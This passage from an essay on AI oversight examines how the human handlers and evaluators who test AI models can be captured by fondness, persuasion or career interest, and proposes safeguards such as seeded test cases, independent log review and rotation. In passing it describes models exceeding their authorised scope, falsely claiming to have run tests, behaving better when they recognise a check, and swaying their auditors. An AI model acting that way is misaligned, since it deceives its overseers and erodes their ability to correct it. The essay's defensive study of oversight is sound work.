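More reassuringly, people did not rate the warm versions as more helpful than the cold ones, and these ratings didn't change over the month. If handlers are similar, they may grow fond of a model without overrating its work. No trial has tested whether they would still report its misconduct fully. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing participants an unflattering log at the end of the month and asking them to summarise it for someone who will decide whether to switch the model off.

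Longer relationships have stronger effects, though the evidence is less controlled. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) notes that people have shown distress on a large scale when companies closed companion apps or changed their personalities. Those events had no control group, and people who choose a companion app presumably want a companion. Testers who chose a job trying to make models fail differ from these users, and have probably seen the model at its worst.

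### Persuasion without friendship

A handler might also adopt a model's view just because the model argues well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

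The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. They moved people about 8 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved people nearly 5 points further than that. Eight hours of practice with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

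The AI seems to have beaten the coached debaters mainly by supplying more reasons than anyone could match or check, and less by building rapport, which matters for anyone supervising handlers. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, its lead vanished. The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. People's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as much as their sense that the AI understood them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were poor at telling when the AI was making things up.

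A handler could keep a proper emotional distance and still absorb the model's account of itself by reading a lot of it. Checking handlers for warmth toward the model would miss this. The risk gives some support to Armstrong's suggestion of limiting an oracle to very short answers, but that limit is impractical for an engineer who needs the model to write software.

There are several reasons not to apply these results directly to handlers. The researchers told the AI to persuade participants about public policies, which the participants had no professional duty to assess. A company doesn't instruct its model to argue for its release, though Hackenburg and colleagues do mention the danger that a misaligned system could sway the people who audit it. The effect also faded, from about 13 points to 2 among participants questioned again five to ten months later. But those participants had talked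 to the AI for a few minutes, while a handler talks to it every working day.

### Bad news that reached the deciders

AI companies do hear bad news from the people who test their models, which suggests that capture is not general among testers. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. Earlier that year, some OpenAI staff who had been given a model built for long tasks saw failures that existing tests had not covered, and the company paused access until it had built new tests and closer monitoring. The research groups METR and Redwood Research publicly documented the Hugging Face attack.

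In these cases, people who worked with a model reported adverse findings to people who could restrict it, even though this went against the company's commercial interest. This is evidence against the idea that daily contact makes handlers useless as a source of warnings.

The list of successes is weaker evidence against partial capture. A model that exceeds its permissions leaves evidence that even a fond handler would find hard to excuse, and automatic monitoring may have detected some of it without relying on anyone's judgement. A captured handler is more likely to dismiss something ambiguous, such as an evasive answer that he blames on a badly worded question. Warnings of that kind that never reached an executive don't appear in the news, so the list can't show how many there were.

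The decision-makers can also fail on their own. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluation may achieve little if the company gives the findings little weight in its decisions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet weighed these claims. If they are true, more candid handlers would have solved only part of the problem, as at Waco.

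### How the post differs from a negotiator's

When a case officer is won over by his source, the damage is usually limited to his judgment of that source. The handlers of an AI model all deal with copies of the same system. Whatever makes it convincing to one of them is likely to work on others, so their errors may coincide, and ten handlers with no complaints may then provide little more evidence than one. An outside evaluator has different training and loyalties but still talks to the same model.

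The model may also be talking to the people who make the decisions. A police commander can leave contact with the gunman to the negotiator, but executives at an AI company presumably use its models for work such as summarising briefing papers. A decision firewall that keeps them out of the test sessions would not cover this use. The model's influence through it would probably be slight on any one day, but none of the human professions has had to deal with such a gap.

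Developers also train models partly on what people approve of. A gunman has one try at winning over the negotiator and must work out how for himself, whereas a model has already been trained on a vast number of human reactions. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually collect these reactions from brief exchanges, where warmth is most appealing, so training may favour charm that people would tire of. Developers can also train a model to be less warm, which nobody can do with a gunman. In the four-week trial, people gradually came to like the cold versions more, so a plainer model for testers need not be unpleasant to work with.

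The bond should be weaker in other respects. Stakeknife's handlers dealt with the same man for years and had to keep him alive. A model often starts a conversation with no memory of the last one, although this may matter less than expected. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier chats, and the added memory made little difference to attachment. A tester also has less reason to feel that a life depends on the report, particularly if the company keeps the weights of retired models.

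Career interests may do more than affection to turn handlers into advocates. Many employees of AI companies own shares in them and have spent years improving their models, as Smith spent years on Leung. This gives them a reason to favour release, whereas Lemoine's sympathy put him at odds with Google. A company that watches only for employees who think the model is a person will miss the much larger number who want it to succeed.

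The greatest advantage over the human cases is that a company can log every exchange with a model and give the log to somebody who has never used it, whereas headquarters had only Smith's word for what Leung told him. The company can also rerun the conversation, which police cannot do with a siege. Someone could have asked LaMDA Lemoine's question a hundred times without the leading assumption, or asked whether it would like people to know that it was *not* sentient, and counted the answers.

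Logs help only if somebody reads them, and a busy company produces far more than people can read. The company may have another model read them, but that brings back the problem of shared errors if the two models had similar training. Reruns can also mislead, because a model that recognises the rerun as a check may behave better than it did with its usual handler. Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, among the reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough.

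### When the handler may have noticed something

A captured handler can still be right about the AI system. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own, and that companies should prepare for it. If that happens, the handlers who work most closely with a model may be the first to notice. Their company would have a financial reason to hope the handlers were wrong, because a model with interests would be harder to sell, retrain or delete.

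Closeness made Archer Blood's staff in Dacca better witnesses, and it may do the same for a model's handlers. An AI company that treated all concern for a model as a sign of capture would lose accurate reports along with biased ones.

A handler's feeling that a model is conscious is a poor guide to whether it is. In the four-week trial, people who talked to the warm versions ended up about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious than people who talked to the cold ones. A single conversation had no such effect. All the versions came from the same model and differed only in how warm they were made, so unless the added warmth also made the model more conscious, the extra belief came from its manner. The trial does not show which group was nearer the truth. People who talked to the cold versions may have been too skeptical, and a handler who works with a curt, businesslike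 model could make the same error.

The model's statements about itself don't settle the matter either. Its developers trained it on human writing, which is full of expressions of feeling, and then trained it in how to describe its own nature, so a denial that it has feelings is about as weak as evidence as a claim that it does.

The independent-reader test is less useful here than in a siege. Two competent people can read the same transcript and disagree because they hold different theories of consciousness, without either being captured. But most of what a handler notices is more specific than "it is conscious", and other people can check it. Suppose a tester reports that a model keeps trying to end one kind of task, even when nothing in the instructions hints at distress. A colleague can repeat the task with neutral wording. If the pattern recurs, the tester has found something real, and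 the company has to work out what it means, even if the tester is fond of the model.

A handler who is right that a model has interests may also be mistaken in thinking it is safe. The man in the shop has interests too, and the police try hard to bring him out alive, but they don't take his word, or the negotiator's, that the gun is empty.

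## Setting up and checking the handler's post for an AI system

An AI company that wants to protect its handlers from capture has to borrow most of its methods from other fields. Two of the closest are nuclear inspection and bank supervision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, where they work among the operator's staff for years and report to managers elsewhere. Bank examiners may also deal with the same large bank for years.

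The table lists the steps in roughly the order a company would take them. "Untested" means nobody appears to have published a trial of the step with people who handle AI systems. Even where AI companies have adopted a step, no published evidence shows that it prevents capture.

| Step | Where it comes from | With AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose handlers whose careers don't depend on the system | Auditing, bank supervision | Partly in use for outside evaluators |
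| 2. Fix what they must report before contact begins | Auditing | Partly in use for outside evaluators |
| 3. Separate observations from recommendations | Experiments on law students | Untested |
| 4. Have a stranger read a sample of the full logs | Bank supervision | Used after incidents, untested as a routine |
| 5. Send complaints to someone other than the handler | The Leung case | Untested |
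| 6. Keep adverse reports in one file | The Leung case | Untested |
| 7. Plant seeded cases | Airport screening | Untested |
| 8. Decide in advance what happens when someone suspects capture | Nuclear inspection, the Leung case | Untested |

### Choosing the handler

The people who know a model best usually helped to build it, and their reputations depend on its success. A company can appoint one of them anyway for their knowledge, hire an outsider who knows less, or choose an employee from a team that gains nothing from the model's release. For daily work, the employee from another team seems the best choice. He can learn about the model on the job, and the company can promise him his next post before he starts. It should also give him as much credit for finding a real fault as for a clean report. *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits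 federal agencies for Congress, lists pay and promotion that reward independence among the defences against capture.

Anthropic bars outside evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Friendship is harder to rule out. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the standards for accountants would probably disqualify METR. But GAO warns that too many restrictions on investments and careers shrink the pool of talent. AI evaluation is a small field, and a strict rule about friendships might leave hardly anyone to do the work. It would be more practical to make evaluators disclose such ties and to keep those with the closest ties away from the most sensitive judgements.

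The company also has to decide how long a handler stays. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, moves the lead examiners of large banks to a different bank every five years, according to GAO (2019). The NRC used to limit resident inspectors to seven years at a site, but extended this to ten because it was struggling to fill the posts, according to Safford (2025) in *Staff Requirements*. These periods are too long to copy, since a company may replace a model within a year or two. A handler who moves from one version to the next has not really changed subjects, so the company should occasionally move him to a different kind of system.

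A more modest option is to have the handler work elsewhere for a short time. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires resident inspectors to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. An AI handler could similarly spend a week testing another developer's model, which would give him something to compare his own with. The NRC (2026) gave itself a red rating for 2025 on its measure of inspectors' objectivity through diverse experience, which suggests that even a modest rule like this may be hard to keep up. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says that one measure under discussion would stop outside evaluators embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but leave the evaluators with nothing to compare the company with.

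When a handler leaves, his successor needs time to learn the job. The NRC (2026) typically allows about three months for the handover at nuclear fuel facilities. The successor may pick up the old handler's excuses for the model along with his knowledge, so he should read the adverse reports and write down his own view of them before the two start working together.

The controller can stay longer if he doesn't deal with the model himself. Bank supervision shows why that condition matters. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports GAO's concern about case managers at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, who have important decision-making authority and can grow close to a bank's managers over the years, even though they aren't always on site.

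### Agreeing what to report

A company can let the handler decide what is worth reporting, or give him a list. His judgement is better for faults that nobody foresaw, but a list is better for faults that a captured handler would rather not mention, because leaving one out then breaks a rule. It makes sense to use both, with a list of things he must always report and a space for anything else. The list might include every action the model took without permission, every false statement it made about its own work, and every test the handler dropped or ran again. Dropped tests matter because, like the questions Miller stopped asking the union leaders, they would otherwise go unnoticed.

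Apollo Research proposes organising embedded evaluations around attempts to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. A company could do the same for its handlers. If it claims, for example, that a model never falsely reports having run a test, it would write down that claim and what would count against it before the handler starts. When he later finds an exception, he can't dismiss it as a kind that never mattered. But the company may not have made any claim about the fault that turns out to matter most.

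An evaluator should also settle who controls the report before he starts working with people he would not want to disappoint. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after both had promised evaluators independence. Anthropic replied that this was not true of all its discussions and that evaluators it already worked with decided what to publish, though it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

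### Reports, readers and complaints

A handler's observations and recommendations belong in separate documents. An observation might be that in 14 of 200 tasks the model claimed to have run a test that it had not run. The recommendation might be to release the model with extra monitoring. Like the law students who listed the weaknesses of their own side, a handler may report the facts accurately and still give bad advice. The company could go further and let only the controller make recommendations, so that the handler would not have to argue a case and perhaps come to believe it. But the handler may understand the remedies best. A reasonable compromise is for him to file his observations first, in a form he can't change, and then write his recommendations.

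The company should also keep the handler's drafts. GAO criticised the OCC for making examination teams delete drafts of key documents, and for not requiring them to record the discussions that led to important decisions. If a fault appears in a handler's first draft but not in his final report, someone can ask why he removed it, though he may have found that it wasn't real.

For the independent-reader test, the controller should give the stranger a random sample of the logs. The rarer the fault the company wants to find, the larger the sample must be. If a fault occurs in one session in a hundred, a random sample of 100 sessions has a 63 per cent chance of including it, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. Finding rarer faults this way takes too much reading, so the stranger should also look at sessions that the handler excluded or called trivial. The company should change its readers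 often, because a person who has read thousands of the model's explanations no longer reads them as a stranger would.

The controller should also watch the handler at work. NRC managers try to observe each inspector on site at least once a year, and their list of questions to consider includes whether the inspector independently verifies what plant staff tell him. This question is particularly relevant to an AI system because a model can give a fluent account of what it has done. A handler who copies that account into his report without checking the record needs correcting, whether or not he is fond of the model.

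When someone complains about the model, the complaint should go to the controller or an incident team. Whoever receives it will usually need to consult the handler, but can send him written questions and reach their own conclusion. They should not tell him who complained. The controller may also ignore complaints, so people must be able to take them to someone else. The NRC has plant operators take concerns about regional staff to the regional administrator, and concerns about the administrator to the administrator's superior.

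Someone other than the handler should keep a single file of all adverse reports about the model. The file has to be short. Smith's supervisors told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that they had no time to read everything Leung had reported, and an AI model produces far more text than she did. Each entry needs only the date, what happened, who resolved it and on what evidence. There is little FBI experience to learn from, because the Inspector General's recommendation to create a section for such reports was still officially open in February 2024.

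NRC managers, by contrast, must make sure that resident inspectors don't track or chart minor issues, which presumably keeps the inspectors focused on safety. An AI company has more reason to count small faults, because a series of minor evasions could be the first sign of something serious and software can do most of the counting.

### Testing the handler with seeded cases

A seeded case is a test item with a known answer, placed unannounced among the handler's ordinary work. Many airports do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. For an AI handler, a colleague could edit a real session so that the model claims to have run a test that it never ran. The company then checks whether the fault appears in the handler's report, because a captured handler may notice a fault and decide that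 it isn't worth mentioning. Somebody must keep a list of the planted faults and remove them from the record before deciders read it, or the company may restrict a model for something it didn't do.

Suppose a sound handler catches 80 per cent of planted faults. The company plants ten and reviews his work if he catches five or fewer. If the cases are independent, the chance that he catches exactly *k* of them is

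$$\binom{10}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{10-k}.$$

Adding up the chances for *k* from 0 to 5 gives about 3 per cent, which is how often the company would wrongly flag a sound handler. Replacing 0.8 with 0.3 gives the chance that it would flag a handler who has slipped to 30 per cent, which is about 95 per cent. But it would flag a handler who has slipped to 60 per cent only 37 per cent of the time.

More cases make it easier to detect the handler who has slipped to 60 per cent. In the table below, the threshold for a review rises with the number of cases to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a sound handler at about 3 per cent.

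| Cases planted | Review if he catches | Sound handler (80%) flagged | Slipped to 60%, flagged | Slipped to 30%, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or fewer | 3% | 37% | 95% |
| 20 | 12 or fewer | 3% | 58% | over 99% |
| 30 | 19 or fewer | 3% | 71% | over 99% |
| 50 | 34 or fewer | 3% | 90% | over 99% |

Fifty cases are a lot to write, and planting them at one a week would take about a year. A handler who slipped halfway through would have his early successes counted in his favour. The company could instead plant ten cases and review anyone who catches six or fewer. This would flag 62 per cent of handlers who have slipped to catching 60 per cent of cases, but also 12 per cent of sound ones. Those false alarms are acceptable if a review only means that somebody reads more of the handler's logs.

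A flag does not prove that a handler has slipped. Suppose one handler in ten has slipped to 60 per cent and the rest are sound. With ten cases and the original threshold, only about 55 per cent of flags would fall on handlers who had slipped. A pass is even weaker evidence, since it lowers the chance that a handler has slipped only from 10 per cent to about 7. Repeating the test also raises the risk of a false flag. A company that runs the ten-case test on a sound handler four times a year has about a 12 per cent chance of flagging him at least once that year.

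#### Why the cases must seem to come from his own system

A handler who excuses everything his own model does may be excellent at finding faults in another, so testing him on another model's sessions would not reveal his bias. Sessions planted to test him must therefore match his own model's usual style and the kind of work he sees. If they look odd, he will spot them.

Cases from another model are still useful for comparison. Suppose the handler catches nine out of ten faults in another model's sessions but only four out of ten in his own model's. If his 13 catches were spread at random over the 20 cases, he would catch four or fewer of his own model's faults only about 3 per cent of the time. Partiality is then a better explanation than tiredness or lack of skill, provided that the two sets are equally difficult. The company can check their difficulty by giving both sets to people who have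 worked with neither model. Those results also show whether 80 per cent was a realistic standard.

The hardest part is choosing which faults to seed. Even a fond handler will probably report a model that deletes a customer's files. Capture is more likely to affect his judgement of an evasive answer, but people may disagree about whether that is a fault, and a seeded case needs a correct verdict known in advance. The best cases are probably faults that most strangers would recognise but that somebody who likes the model could explain away.

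### Warning signs

The Inspector General's review of the Leung case shows four signs a controller can look for without a formal test. Each can have an innocent explanation, so the controller should check before drawing a conclusion.

- The handler defends the model before describing what it did. He may simply be tired of answering the same mistaken complaint. The controller can ask him for a description with no explanation in it, which a sound handler should be able to give.
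- He has exemptions from the rules. Some rules don't fit the work, such as one that requires a second person at tests that run all night. An exemption is more worrying if it has no end date or nobody remembers the reason for it.
- He explains away every adverse report. They may all be wrong, especially if they come from one team that misuses the model. The controller can ask what evidence would change his mind, and have someone else repeat one of the incidents.
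- Only he knows the file. The company may never have given him a colleague. The controller can send him on leave for a week and see whether somebody else can do the job from the records.

Smith showed all four, and from 1996 his superior even let him sign his own messages to headquarters about Leung. But a quieter handler might show none of the four.

A controller should also check whether the handler dislikes the model, because such a handler can mislead deciders as badly as one who has grown fond of it. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism".

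### When someone suspects capture

The company should write its plan for suspected capture before the handler starts, while nobody has a particular person in mind. The plan should specify who will investigate, who may know about the investigation, and how decision-makers should treat the handler's reports in the meantime.

The FBI had to work out much of this after the allegation of spring 2000. Officials decided not to give Smith a polygraph because they didn't want to alert him, although he already knew about the allegation. Once he had retired, the FBI could no longer compel him to take one. When it finally authorised an investigation of Leung, everyone assigned to it had to pass a polygraph first, which delayed the start by several months. Later, headquarters and the Los Angeles office blamed each other for the lack of progress. A company that has already chosen and cleared an investigator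 can avoid most of these problems.

The company also has to choose between removing the handler at once and leaving him in place during the inquiry. Removing him keeps him from influencing the next decision, but the company loses his knowledge and appears to have already judged him. If the suspicion rests on one failed test, it seems better to leave him in place, stop taking his silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, and have a stranger reread his recent logs. Decision-makers can meanwhile postpone anything they couldn't undo. If there is evidence that he has hidden something, the company should take him off the model the same day.

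If the inquiry confirms capture, the company should move the handler to another system without cutting his pay. The NRC tells managers to correct a loss of objectivity immediately and to address any need for training. Punishing him for a sincere error would mostly teach his colleagues to hide their sympathies. Someone should then review his old reports, because decision-makers may still be relying on them.

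### What the checks cost

People say less when they think someone is checking on them. A handler who knows that his drafts will stay on file may stop writing down half-formed doubts, which are often the most useful part of his notes. Employees may also become wary of outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three employees OpenAI fired believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Reuters adds that AI companies have discussed having their own staff observe embedded evaluators at work, which would probably discourage employees from confiding in the evaluators.

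Rotation reduces expertise, and the posts can be hard to fill. Hanson (2025), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, supported longer tours for nuclear inspectors for this reason and suggested accepting applicants with a wider range of scientific backgrounds. An AI company that rotates its handlers often may end up with people who are impartial because they don't yet understand the model.

Handlers may also report too much in order to look tough. If a test contains only planted faults, the easiest way to pass it is to report everything. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 sessions contain a real fault. A sound handler who catches 80 per cent of the faults and wrongly reports 5 per cent of the clean sessions raises 65 alarms, 16 of them correct. A handler trying to look tough might catch 95 per cent of the faults but wrongly report half of the clean sessions. He raises 509 alarms, 19 of them correct, and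 deciders will soon stop reading them. The company should therefore also plant sessions that look suspicious but are harmless, and count how many he reports.

Finally, the checks give deciders new grounds for dismissing reports they don't like. An executive can call a worried handler hostile in order to release a model, or call a satisfied handler captured in order to retire it. GAO recommends that bank supervisors record divergent views and the reasons and evidence used to resolve them. An AI company could likewise require any decider who sets aside a handler's report to write down why and attach the evidence. The fact that a handler has worked with the model for a long time is not, by itself, a good reason to ignore his report.
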